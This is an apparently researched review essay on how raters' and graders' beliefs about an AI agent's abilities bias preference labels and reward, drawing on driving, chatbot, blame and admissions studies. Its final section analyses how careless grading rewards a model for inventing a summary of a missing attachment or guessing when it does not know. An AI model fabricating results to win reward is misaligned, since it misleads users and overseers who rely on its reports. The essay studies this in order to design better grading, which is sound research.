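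This alternative drops the start value, which people in the delivery game had given only half its expected weight. Knox and colleagues tried a similar formula on their human data, and it never produced better rewards than regret did. But their version used the true value of the final state, so it couldn't have shown any benefit from allowing for mistaken beliefs. *SP3O* (2026) proposes another compromise between partial return and regret, on the grounds that raters may know only part of what regret requires and may learn some of that by watching the segments.

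Raters will probably find it hardest to recognise the best decision when the agent has more information than they do. Marklund and Van Roy point out that people build AI systems partly to make decisions that humans can't make well. An agent that finds a better route than the rater knew about can seem to have made a mistake, and training on regret-based labels would then teach it to avoid that route.

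Dandekar and colleagues show that regret-based preferences can lead to disastrous policies even when the rater knows the best decision. This happens because the rater judges a segment as if the best possible continuation will follow, and the trained agent may be unable to carry it out.

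## The driving study: preferences measured against what the agent is thought able to do

In a 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Dandekar and colleagues replaced the regret model's perfect agent with whatever agent the rater has in mind. They then asked which agent a rater ought to have in mind, and ran an experiment with driving clips to test whether people's beliefs about an agent's skill affect their preferences.

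### Putting the rater's belief into the formula

Write π̂ for the policy that the rater imagines the agent following, and Q̂ and V̂ for the values of actions and states under that policy. The imagined advantage of an action is then:

Â(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − V̂(s)

A segment's score is the sum of Â over its steps. The same logistic function as before turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

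If the rater imagines the best possible policy, the formula is the regret model. If the rater imagines the agent's usual behaviour, Â is the quantity MacGlashan and colleagues used to describe people's scores. The formula applies even if the imagined policy is inaccurate or impossible.

When every action has a certain outcome, the values of the states in the middle cancel out again:

score = partial return + V̂(end) − V̂(start)

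A rater's opinion of the agent affects the score in two opposite ways. A rater who thinks highly of the agent expects it to do well from where the segment ends, which raises the score, but also thinks it should have done well from where the segment started, which lowers the score. If two segments start in the same situation, V̂(start) cancels out, so of these two expectations, only the one about the future affects the choice.

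### The safe path and the risky path

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that has to choose between a safe path and a risky one. The risky path ends in +10 if the agent makes no mistake and −10 if it does. An agent that errs with probability p therefore gets, on average:

10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p

A rater who believes p is 0.2 values the risky path at 6 points and prefers it. If p is actually 0.7, the agent trained on that preference takes the risky path and loses 4 points on average.

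To see what the formula predicts, suppose the safe path gives 2 points for certain. Two clips start at the fork and stop just after it, one on each path, so neither contains any reward.

| What the rater believes about the agent | Value of the risky path | Chance that the rater prefers the risky clip |
|---|---|---|
| It never errs (the regret model) | 10 | 99.97% |
| It errs 20% of the time | 6 | 98% |
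| It errs 70% of the time | −4 | 0.2% |

A rater who only added up the rewards in the clips would be indifferent between them. The raters in the table are all highly consistent, so the label depends almost entirely on the rater's belief about p.

If the safe path is worth 2 points, the risky path is better whenever p, the agent's error rate, is below 0.4. A rater who believes p is 0.1 when it is really 0.3 has badly underestimated it but still gives the right label. A much smaller mistake, believing p is 0.39 when it is really 0.41, leads to the wrong label, but the path the rater prefers is worth only 0.2 points less than the safe one.

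Underestimating the agent also loses points. If p is really 0.2 and the rater believes it is 0.7, the trained agent takes the safe 2 points when it could have had 6. In this example, that 4-point loss is smaller than the 6 points lost through overconfidence, but it is harder to notice because nothing visibly goes wrong.

### Which belief a rater should have

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that leads to the best trained policy. Usually this means believing that the agent will follow the best policy that training can reach.

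As with the delivery robot on the steps, an action is worth recommending only if the trained agent will do well after taking it. A rater who overestimates the trained agent will recommend actions that need skills it won't have, and one who underestimates it will steer it away from actions it could have learned to complete.

This isn't always true, because some agents can't follow a rater's advice separately in each situation. Suppose a robot's sensor can't distinguish wet floors from dry ones. The best it can do is use a single speed for both, which may be wrong for each. If raters correctly label the best speed for each floor, the robot can't follow both labels, and training will produce a compromise that may be bad.

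A bigger practical difficulty is that when labelling starts, nobody knows how good the agent will become, and that may depend on the labels. An agent that errs 70% of the time on the risky path might get down to 10% with practice. But if raters judge it by its early attempts and teach it to take the safe path, it doesn't get that practice, and the raters never find out whether it could have improved.

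COACH partly avoids this problem because its trainers only have to judge the current agent. Preference labels are often still used after the agent has changed, so raters have to guess further ahead.

### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues use the term *agent-labeler disagreement* for the gap between the rater's belief and the ideal one. Write δ for the size of the gap, measured as an error in the value of an action. They prove that the resulting loss is at most:

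δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor on later rewards. The reasoning has two parts. First, suppose the rater overrates one action by δ. The agent will switch to that action only if it looked at least as good as the best one, so its real value can be at most δ lower. The same holds if the rater underrates the best action by δ. Each wrong choice therefore costs at most δ.

Second, the agent may return to the same situation and make the same wrong choice at every step. Later losses count for less, so the total is at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). This limit is 10δ when γ = 0.9 and 100δ when γ = 0.99.

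In the fork example, the rater valued the risky path at 6 when it was worth −4, so δ is 10. The actual loss was 6 points, the difference between −4 and the safe 2. With γ = 0.9, the bound would allow a loss of up to 100. The bound is this loose because it covers an agent that repeats its mistake forever, while the agent in the example chooses only once.

The bound covers only the harm done by a wrong belief. It assumes that raters answer as the preference model predicts, that there are enough labels to recover the values behind their answers, and that the agent then chooses the highest-value action. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these assumptions. The bound also can't be calculated in advance, since δ depends on the ideal belief and therefore on how good the agent will turn out to be. It is mostly useful as a qualitative guarantee that small misjudgments of the agent's abilities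 can't do unlimited damage.

A corollary extends the result to raters who make several mistakes, with δ as the largest mistake. But the argument works only if the rater misjudges no more than one action in each state.

Suppose a robot chooses between two routes every morning, with γ = 0.9. The main road earns 1 point a day and the shortcut earns nothing. Taking the main road every day is worth 10 in total, and taking the shortcut today and the main road from then on is worth 9. A rater values these options at 9.4 and 9.6, each wrong by 0.6, and so prefers the shortcut. A robot trained on this preference takes the shortcut every day and earns 0, a loss of 10. Under the corollary, the loss should be at most 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

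The rater has underrated one route and overrated the other, so the errors add up to 1.2. Using their sum gives a limit of 12, which covers the loss. Doubling the bound to 2δ/(1 − γ) therefore fixes it, and the general conclusion still holds. But the case the original bound leaves out is not unusual. It arises, for example, when someone thinks a robot is better on stairs and worse on ramps than it really is.

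### Simulated raters on a grid

Dandekar and colleagues also tested the theory on a grid, using programs instead of human raters. They varied the agent's noise, meaning how often its moves went wrong, and separately varied how much noise the simulated rater assumed. They then trained agents on the raters' preferences and compared the total rewards the agents earned.

Assuming a perfect agent often led to worse policies than allowing for its mistakes. However, the right belief didn't always win:

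| True noise | Noise assumed by the rater | Return of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 3.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.47 |

The rater who wrongly thought the agent never slipped produced an agent that earned more than twice as much. A false belief can easily be harmless at low noise, as in the fork example, where any p below 0.4 gives the same label, but that would explain equal earnings, not this gap.

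The result may be partly due to chance. Another possible reason is that a rater who expects no mistakes sees bigger differences between good and bad actions. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes will lose some of the benefit of its good decisions, so the values of its options are closer together. In the preference model, smaller differences make answers less consistent. Expecting no mistakes, though slightly wrong, might therefore produce more consistent labels, which could matter more than the bias when labels are limited. If so, the belief that is ideal in theory is best only when there are plenty of labels.

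### The driving experiment

This matters only if real people take an agent's skill into account. The partial return and regret models both imply that they don't, because the rewards in a clip and the best available decisions stay the same whatever the rater thinks of the driver.

To test this, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and analysed the answers of 46 in each of three groups. One group first watched a video of good driving, another watched one of bad driving, and the third saw no video. Each person then compared 15 pairs of driving clips. The clips showed only legal driving, so people couldn't choose just by spotting an offence. If raters take the driver's skill into account, someone who has just seen good driving should be more willing to prefer a manoeuvre that only a good driver can finish safely.

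| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| All three groups | p = 0.033 |
| Good video against bad video | p = 0.015, Cliff's delta 0.31 |
| Good video against no video | No significant difference |
| Bad video against no video | No significant difference |

Cliff's delta measures how far two groups overlap. For two people chosen at random, one from each group, it is the chance that the first scores higher minus the chance that the second does. Without ties, a delta of 0.31 means that the first person scores higher about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. So the video had a moderate effect, and the groups still overlapped a great deal.

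The statistical evidence is weak but not negligible. Multiplying the p-value of 0.015 by three, to correct for the three pairwise comparisons, gives 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The study may have been too small to detect a difference from the no-video group. If people who see no video assume the agent has middling skill, the good video would move them one way and the bad video the other, each by perhaps half the total difference between the two video groups. With 46 people per group, a study has roughly a one in four chance of detecting an effect that small. But this also means the experiment can't show whether people overestimate or underestimate an agent by default, which an employer of raters would most want to know.

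Dandekar and colleagues kept only the answers that people gave with high confidence. This reduces guessing but weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. If the bad video made people less confident, the filter removed different kinds of answers from different groups, which could account for some of the gap. Close comparisons are also common in real labelling, and the experiment provides little evidence about them.

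The researchers checked that the videos had changed people's beliefs by having a language model read participants' free-text responses. This makes it more plausible that the videos worked as intended, but a model's reading is a rough measure. The check also doesn't establish that the beliefs caused the preferences. A video of bad driving could remind people of accidents and make them more cautious about all driving. One way to separate these explanations would be to show participants the bad video and tell half of them that its driver is not the one they will rate.

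Nobody trained a policy on the human labels, so the experiment is evidence only that beliefs about skill affect preferences. The claim that correcting those beliefs produces better agents depends on the theorem and the simulation, including the result where the wrong belief did better. No one appears to have published a replication.

### The same AI under different descriptions

Further evidence comes from *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), which kept an AI's behaviour the same and changed only what people were told about it. Participants planned a trip with what they thought was a chatbot. The replies came from five hired customer-support workers, who didn't know what each participant had been told. Some participants read that the bot was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", others read that it was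 modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", and a control group got no description. After exclusions, mainly of people who suspected a human, 140 participants remained.

| Mean rating, out of 5 | Described as less competent | Described as more competent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the conversation | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, afterwards | 4.02 | 3.58 |
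| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The descriptions changed expectations as intended, but after using the service, people who had expected a toddler liked it better than people who had expected a professional. Khadpe and colleagues found no significant differences in the kinds of words people used in the conversations, so the descriptions probably changed the ratings more than they changed the service. In a second experiment with five levels of described competence, only the toddler description brought a substantial benefit.

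Psychologists call this a *contrast* effect, because people rate the difference between what they expected and what they got. The opposite is *assimilation*, where people see what they expected to see. Khadpe and colleagues found some signs of assimilation for warmth. People were more willing to cooperate with a bot they had been told was like someone friendly.

The contrast effect and the fork example seem to conflict, but the belief-based formula allows for both. People rated the bot after the trip was fully booked, so their opinion of it couldn't change V̂(end). A higher opinion could only raise V̂(start), what the bot should have achieved, and so lower the score. In the fork example, the clip stops while the agent still has work to do, so a higher opinion also raises V̂(end) for choices that need skill, which makes the rater favour the risky path. The comparison is loose, since usability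 ratings aren't advantages, but it suggests that the same belief can bias scores for finished work and preferences between unfinished clips in opposite directions.

It also suggests that comparing two finished answers from the same model gives safer labels, because an inflated opinion of the model raises V̂(start) for both and cancels out. The inflation doesn't cancel when the rater scores one answer at a time or compares answers from two models with different reputations.

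A more recent experiment with real chatbots found a different pattern. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. A web page introduced the model with a name, a release year and capability scores. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a stronger model than the one they were using for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. Everyone then used the model to recreate a picture, write a job application message, and invent funny acronyms.

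Before the tasks, people promised a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for people promised a weaker one. Afterwards the first group lowered their ratings and the second raised theirs, but a gap remained. The gap shows assimilation, the reverse of what Khadpe and colleagues found for competence. Model quality can't explain it, because the people promised a stronger model were, on average, using weaker ones.

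In their step-by-step account, Morabito and colleagues place the first survey before the page that described the model, but this order is probably wrong. If the survey had come first, the page couldn't have caused the initial difference, and a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0009). The rest of the paper also treats the survey as coming after the page.

The same experiment also found a contrast effect. After each task, people rated whether the model had fallen short of their expectations, met them or exceeded them, on a scale from 1 to 3. For the acronyms, people promised a weaker model gave an average of 2.37, and those promised a stronger one gave 2.06 (p = 0.013). So participants still thought more highly of the model with the better description, but rated its performance lower relative to their expectations. Which bias a label contains may depend on whether people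 are asked how good the model is, which invites assimilation, or how well it did, which invites contrast.

The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of what people made. According to a GPT-5 grader, quality depended on which model they were really using. The grader agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, which was not very well. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their impressions of it changed, with standardized effects of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two impression scales. Quality did not, with effects of −0.01 and 0.11. Morabito and colleagues conclude that anyone who collects user ratings should either hide the model's identity or measure users' expectations and adjust for them.

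### When the rater is a language model

Language models that act as raters can respond to a name too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged their own and each other's texts. Adding authors' names changed the results a lot. Gemini's preference for texts labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51%, and Gemini's own texts did worse when their label was visible.

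It isn't clear that these judges were applying anything like a belief about capability. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that the labels were real product names, so a preference for one's own label is hard to separate from the product's reputation. A judge that has learned Claude's reputation from its training data might be assimilating its ratings to that reputation, as the people who read a flattering web page did.

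Newer models may be less easily swayed, at least in one respect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined eight model judges of medical answers, all of which favoured answers from their own model. Naming the author of every answer reduced this bias by only about 8%, and the change wasn't statistically significant for seven of the eight judges. The judges were apparently responding to features of the writing, such as style. But the study measured how much each judge favoured its own model, so it could miss a general tendency to give higher marks to answers from a model with a strong reputation.

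### What to tell raters

Dandekar and colleagues advise that people who employ raters should tell them about the agent's limitations and show them how it currently behaves. Both measures take little effort, and the driving experiment suggests that even a short video can make a difference.

Telling people what an AI can do may change their beliefs less reliably than showing them. Khadpe and colleagues lowered people's expectations with a single sentence, from 2.99 in the control group to 2.41. But *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) describes an experiment in which people were warned to expect poor performance from an AI that didn't exist. They still performed better and responded faster when they thought it was helping them. Beliefs about AI can also outlast experience with it. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*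 (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues told people that an adaptive AI was helping them with word puzzles. No AI was helping, but people's raised expectations of their own performance persisted after they had done the puzzles.

A questionnaire may not reliably show employers whether a briefing has worked. In another sham-AI experiment, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants clicked on targets and credited differences in their performance to AI features that weren't there. The researchers suggest that such expectations may affect how people experience a system without showing up in their ratings of it.

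A related task provides some direct evidence for showing raters the agent's behaviour. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), people taught a robot by choosing examples for it, and in some conditions the robot signalled what it had learned so far. The signals gave teachers a more accurate understanding of the robot, but they improved its learning only when it had started with a biased idea of the task. When the robot lacked the information it needed to learn the task at all, the signals still improved teachers' understanding but not the robot's performance. Some teachers also overestimated a robot that gave only partial feedback, possibly because they took its confidence on one point as general confidence.

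The ideal belief is about what the agent will be able to do after training, so its current behaviour is also a poor guide. Raters who watched a video of a robot's first week would steer it away from stairs that it will soon be able to climb. A briefing would work better if it also included a forecast of the agent's abilities, perhaps based on how much earlier versions improved. But the forecast could be wrong, and then every rater who trusted it would make the same mistake.

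Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibrating raters, which means giving them an accurate picture of what the agent can do, from manipulating them, which means planting a false picture to get the labels the employer wants. In theory, an honest employer has little to lose, because accurate beliefs usually lead to the best agent. The grid simulation with noise of 0.1 was an exception, where an employer interested only in the agent's return would have done better to let the raters keep thinking that the agent never slipped.

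## Constraints that judges know about and still ignore

A rater may know from a briefing that a robot's route was closed, or that a chatbot couldn't search the web, and still mark the AI down as if it could have done better. Psychologists have studied this failure in judgments of people since the 1960s and call it *correspondence bias*, which means crediting or blaming a person for what the situation caused.

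### The essay experiment

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 Duke University students a short essay about Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer, and asked what its writer really thought of Castro. Depending on the group, the exam question told the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, to criticise it, or to choose a side. Readers then predicted the writer's views on ten statements about Cuba, which gave a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

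If an essay written to order reveals nothing about its writer, readers should give both assigned writers the same score, probably close to what they expect of an average student. But they gave the assigned defender 44.1 and the assigned critic 22.9. The readers' own views averaged 32.

Jones and Harris ran two more experiments. The first presented the essay as the opening of a college debate, with the side chosen by the team's adviser. In the second, people heard a recorded speech about racial segregation by a student from the North or the South, who had a list of ready-made arguments to use. The scale in that experiment ran from 15 to 105, with high scores for opposing segregation.

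| Experiment | Speaker chose the side (pro / anti) | Someone else chose it (pro / anti) | Share of the gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam essay on Castro | 59.6 / 17.4 | 44.1 / 22.9 | 50% |
| Debate speech on Castro | 57.7 / 22.9 | 41.3 / 23.7 | 51% |
| Segregation speech, Northerner | 37.7 / 90.1 | 59.7 / 89.5 | 57% |
| Segregation speech, Southerner | 28.9 / 80.8 | 47.9 / 73.2 | 49% |

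So people did allow for the assignment, but about half of the gap between the two sides remained each time.

Participants in the debate experiment knew that the speaker had little choice. Those who read the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the speaker's freedom of choice at 2.08 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some participants had to write a speech for an assigned side themselves before reading the other student's, but this made no systematic difference to their ratings.

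A better defence of the readers is that assigned writers still chose their own arguments, so a convincing case for Castro might be weak evidence of sympathy for him. Jones and Harris accepted this, and expected the effect to disappear if a speaker merely read out someone else's text. They still thought people gave the performance too much weight, but their experiments don't establish how much weight was right, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining half was a mistake.

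The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. In the first experiment, scores for the assigned defender had a standard deviation of 12, compared with 3 or 4 in the other groups. Some readers apparently took the essay at face value, while others dismissed it almost entirely. Raters given the same briefing might differ just as much in how they apply it.

Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, repeated the experiment with a robot. They showed 231 people a one-minute speech for or against legalising medical marijuana, given by either a person or Pepper, a humanoid robot. They told participants that the speaker had either chosen the position or been assigned it. Participants then rated what the speaker "truly believes" from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it). For assigned speeches, the human speaker scored 5.31 when arguing for legalisation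 and 4.00 when arguing against it, while the robot scored 5.63 and 2.48. The robot's gap was more than twice as wide as the human's, and almost as wide as when the robot had supposedly chosen its position.

It's hard to call this an error, though, because it isn't clear what a robot's true belief would be. A judge who takes the question to mean "what did its programmers build it to say?" has no reason to care whether the robot chose its side.

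### Lenient and strict grading

Someone reading an assigned essay can't know how much the assignment changes what a typical writer says. Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013) argue in *Inflated Applicants* that participants in many earlier experiments likewise had no way to measure the effect of the situation. They therefore gave judges that effect in the same units as the performance. A judge could estimate a student's ability, for example, by subtracting the average grade at the student's college from the student's own grade.

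| Who judged | What they knew about the situation | How far they corrected for it |
|---|---|---|
| 23 university admissions staff | Each applicant's grades, the college's average, and the difference | About half |
| 129 executive-education students | Each airport's punctuality before and after the manager arrived | About 85% |
| 156 online participants | Which contestants the researchers had scored leniently, and that they had picked them at random | Very little |
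| Four real business schools | Uncertain | No detectable correction |

The first two figures in the last column are rough calculations from the average judgments. They compare how much a candidate gained from a better individual performance with how much the same candidate gained from an easier situation.

The admissions staff had more than five years' experience on average. They judged nine fictional applicants from colleges that Swift and colleagues described as similar in quality and selectivity. The average grade was about 2.4 out of 4 at colleges with strict grading, 3.0 at those in the middle, and 3.6 at those with lenient grading. Each applicant was 0.3 above their college's average, exactly average, or 0.3 below it. Staff admitted 26% of the above-average students from strict colleges and 30% of the below-average students from lenient ones.

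They did take the grading into account, however. An applicant with a grade of 3.3 got in 87% of the time from a college with an average of 3.0, but only 30% of the time from one with an average of 3.6. They also seemed to know the right rule. When asked, they said on average that a college's average and the applicant's own grade were about equally important. But they didn't apply the rule fully, even though each application stated how far the student was above or below average and they could look back over all nine applicants before making their final choices.

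One possible explanation is that they didn't believe what the researchers told them about the colleges. In the real world, American colleges with higher average grades tend to rank higher. An expert might find it hard to set that knowledge aside for an experiment.

This explanation doesn't work for the online study, in which contestants guessed people's weights from photographs. Swift and colleagues picked three of six contestants at random and counted their guesses as correct only if they were within 4 pounds of the true weight. For the other three, anything within 30 pounds counted. Participants knew this, could see every guess beside the true weight, and won lottery tickets if the contestants they backed did well in a second round, where everyone faced the same standard. Even so, 81% of the contestants they backed came from the leniently scored group, when full correction would have given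 about 50%. Their picks did only slightly worse in the second round than the three most accurate contestants from the first, averaging 3.56 correct answers out of 10 compared with 3.67.

The executives did much better. They rated twelve airport managers, half at airports where 85% of flights had historically left on time and half at airports where 70% had. On a seven-point scale, managers at the punctual airports scored only about half a point higher for the same change from the airport's past record. Each profile showed the five years before the manager arrived next to the five years after, which may have led the executives to judge the change. Some of the half-point difference might be fair, since raising punctuality from 85% to 90% could be harder than from 70% to 75%.

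The main analysis of the business-school data covered more than 17,000 real applicants. Among applicants with the same grades, those from leniently graded colleges had no detectable disadvantage, although fully correcting for the leniency would have given them a large one. But the schools may not have known how the colleges graded. The admissions staff in the first study estimated that they had this information for only 61.5% of real candidates. Lenient grading may also be correlated with strengths that the analysis didn't measure. For both reasons, this is the weakest evidence that people ignore constraints they know about.

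### Blame and the alternatives people imagine

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) tested whether people assign less blame for a crash when the situation was difficult. In the larger of two experiments, 317 people each read five stories in which a human driver or an automated car made a mistake and crashed. The situations were simple, novel or complex, depending on the participant's group. Average blame per story was about 73 points out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

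So people did make allowances for hard situations, but they made less allowance for the limits of machines. They thought the same situations were harder for an automated car than for a human and that the automated car was more likely to make a mistake, yet they blamed it more overall. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even while believing that machines drive worse. The stories described each crash as a mistake, which implies that a better action was available, but they didn't establish whether the automated car was able to take it.

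In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues described six traffic incidents to 206 people, telling half that an autonomous system was driving and the other half that an experienced human was. They said that both drivers had "an impeccable safety record". The autonomous system got more blame than the human in five incidents but less in the sixth, in which pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect machines to react faster and humans to be better at anticipating hazards.

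A follow-up with 200 more people tested this by varying how much warning the driver had. In one version, a pedestrian at the kerb faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out. In another, the pedestrian faced away and stepped backwards into the road. With little warning, people blamed the machine more, and with clear warning they blamed the human more. The effect was small (p = 0.032), but a general prejudice against machines wouldn't produce a reversal.

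People therefore seem to imagine that the machine could have swerved instantly and the human could have braked early. Neither response has to be realistic. The stories included no reaction times or sensor ranges, so participants had to infer the car's abilities from their beliefs about machines in general. A lack of detail may itself increase blame. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, by Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, found in an experiment with 2,647 people that automated cars got more blame than human drivers when the description left out the details of the accident.

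Sometimes people imagine an alternative that the car couldn't have had. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* examined crashes that weren't the automated car's fault. People focused on the lack of control of the person inside. They imagined that person driving, assumed the person would have avoided the crash, and concluded that the technology had got in the way. As a result, they held the car's maker more liable than either a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car. The automated system couldn't necessarily hand over to a human, and people had no evidence that a human would have done better.

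*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest match to a constraint that judges recognise and then disregard, although the constrained agent is a human. In its scenario, a car drives itself for a long time, then suddenly asks its driver to take over, and the driver fails to do so. Each of 250 people read one of five versions, in which the driver had either been paying attention or been distracted, for a short or a long time, by the car's entertainment system or by daydreaming.

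Participants understood that distraction made it harder to take over. On a 100-point scale, they rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower than attentive ones for awareness of the situation, and they rated less aware drivers as less able to avoid the crash. But their ratings of the driver's ability had no detectable effect on how much responsibility they assigned. They assigned distracted drivers about 10 points more responsibility than attentive ones, and daydreamers about as much as drivers who had chosen to look for a podcast. They did not shift any of the blame to the car or its manufacturer.

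These judgments make more sense if people were thinking of what the driver could have done earlier. According to The Psychologist, many participants thought that the driver should have expected the automation to fail, and some pointed out that the driver had chosen this kind of car. Someone who can't stop a crash in its last second may still be responsible for getting into that position. This argument is reasonable for the podcast listener but weaker for the daydreamer, because people are bad at supervising a machine for long periods, and Beckers and colleagues argue that carmakers should expect drivers' attention to lapse. The participants recognised that the driver couldn't prevent the crash at the last moment, but they may have overlooked how hard it was to stay attentive until then.

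Judgments of an AI that follows orders raise a similar problem. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI that hacks bank accounts for a user. People gave the AI 74 points of blame out of 100 when the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the method, but 47 when the user had ordered the hacking. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as less autonomous. The 47 points needn't be a mistake, though, since people may have thought that the AI could refuse. Whether it could depends on the particular system, and the story didn't include that detail.

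*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed humans and machines equally for breaking norms. Where people do treat machines more harshly, professional training may not remove the difference. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human driver for an identical accident.

### How much of this applies to paid raters

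None of these people were labelling an AI's behaviour to train it, so applying the results to paid raters is an inference. The driving-preference experiment showed that information about an agent's skill can change which clip people prefer, but it didn't show whether their preferences change enough.

The admissions staff are probably the closest comparison, since they were professionals doing a familiar task with the relevant facts in front of them. Suppose a chatbot's search tool is down, which makes its answer 4 points worse on a 10-point scale, and a rater adds back half of that. The answer still loses 2 points for something the chatbot couldn't control. Like an inflated opinion of a model, this error cancels out only when the rater compares two answers that it affects equally.

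Ignoring the broken tool is an error when the employer asks the rater to judge whether the chatbot made good decisions. A rater scoring how useful the answer was to the customer should ignore the tool, because the reason an answer fell short doesn't change how useful it was.

Raters judge far more cases than most participants in these experiments, but practice may not help much without feedback. Raters rarely find out what an AI could have done instead, just as admissions staff rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have done, so both could repeat the same mistake for years without noticing.

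Working conditions could strengthen or weaken the bias. Swift and colleagues cite earlier research in which people showed more of it when they were stressed, distracted or busy, and less when they felt accountable to others. Auditing raters' labels might therefore reduce the bias, and setting high quotas might increase it. Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, a teaching page about the essay experiment, lists the mental effort of revising a first impression as one possible cause. Raters who spend only seconds on each comparison, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did, have little time for such revision.

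Instructing raters to make allowances probably won't be enough either. The admissions staff already agreed with such a rule, and Swift and colleagues had done the subtraction for them. Removing the misleading figure might work better. If three of ten software tests couldn't run because a file was missing, the rater could see "7 of 7 runnable tests passed" instead of "7 of 10". None of these studies tried this, and someone would have to know which tests could have run.

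Replacing human judges with language models might not solve the problem. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) tested how models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters explain people's successes and failures. Smaller models relied more on external causes, such as luck or task difficulty, while larger ones preferred causes within the person. These models are much less capable than those of late 2026, and a preference for one kind of explanation doesn't show that a model would overlook a constraint described in its instructions. Anyone using a model judge could check by having it score the same answer with and without a note that the search tool was down, then comparing the scores.

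## Language models graded on tasks they cannot do

The admissions staff could see each college's average grade but didn't fully correct for it. Graders of language models often lack the equivalent information. They may see a question and an answer without seeing that the search tool returned an error, that the user's attachment never arrived, or that the model had no permission to change a booking. Other tasks have no solution, such as writing a program that passes two contradictory tests. All of these tasks are infeasible, meaning that the model can't complete them as set. Graders can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a model can't do a task when it can.

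These are wrong beliefs about what the model can do, as in the driving study, but they are often about its equipment more than its skill. The grader may be a person, a language model acting as a judge, or a program that runs tests.

### What an honest admission earns

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise an attached report, but the attachment is missing. The chatbot can say so, or it can invent a summary. A grader who thinks the report was there scores the admission 0, because the chatbot seems to have failed at an easy task. The grader doesn't check summaries carefully, and so passes an invented one 60% of the time.

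| What the grader believes | Average score for admitting the problem | Average score for inventing a summary |
|---|---|---|
| The report was attached | 0 | 0.6 |
| The report was missing | 1 | 0 |

Training the chatbot to score higher teaches it to invent summaries if its graders think the report was attached, and to admit that the report is missing if they know it is.

An invented answer scores higher than an honest one only because the grader makes two mistakes. The grader wrongly believes the task is feasible, so the honest answer scores 0, and checks carelessly, so the invented answer scores 0.6. A grader who held the same false belief but caught every invention would give both answers 0, and training would favour neither.

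In practice, some graders will know about the problem and others won't. Let q be the share of infeasible tasks whose graders know, and let r be the rate at which inventions pass with the other graders. Admitting the problem earns q on average, and inventing a result earns (1 − q) × r. Honesty therefore pays better when:

q > r / (1 + r)

If inventions pass 60% of the time, at least 37.5% of graders have to know. If only 10% pass, about 9% is enough.

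Pass rates in this range are plausible for automatic judges. In *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gave model judges recordings of people doing long computer tasks. They paired some recordings with instructions for a similar task, which the recorded work didn't satisfy. On the harder set of tasks, GPT-5.5 with tools for inspecting the recording accepted 10% of the mismatched work, while Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a smaller model without such tools, accepted 56%. But the recordings showed real work on the wrong task, and completely invented work might be easier to spot.

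### Exams that give nothing for "I don't know"

A similar incentive exists when a question has an answer but the model doesn't know it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analysed graders that give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Abstaining is never the best choice under such a grader, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right, and guessing that answer has a positive expected score. For example, a guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries.

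Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a model to score answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer with some made-up details.

Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect this from answering:

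p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

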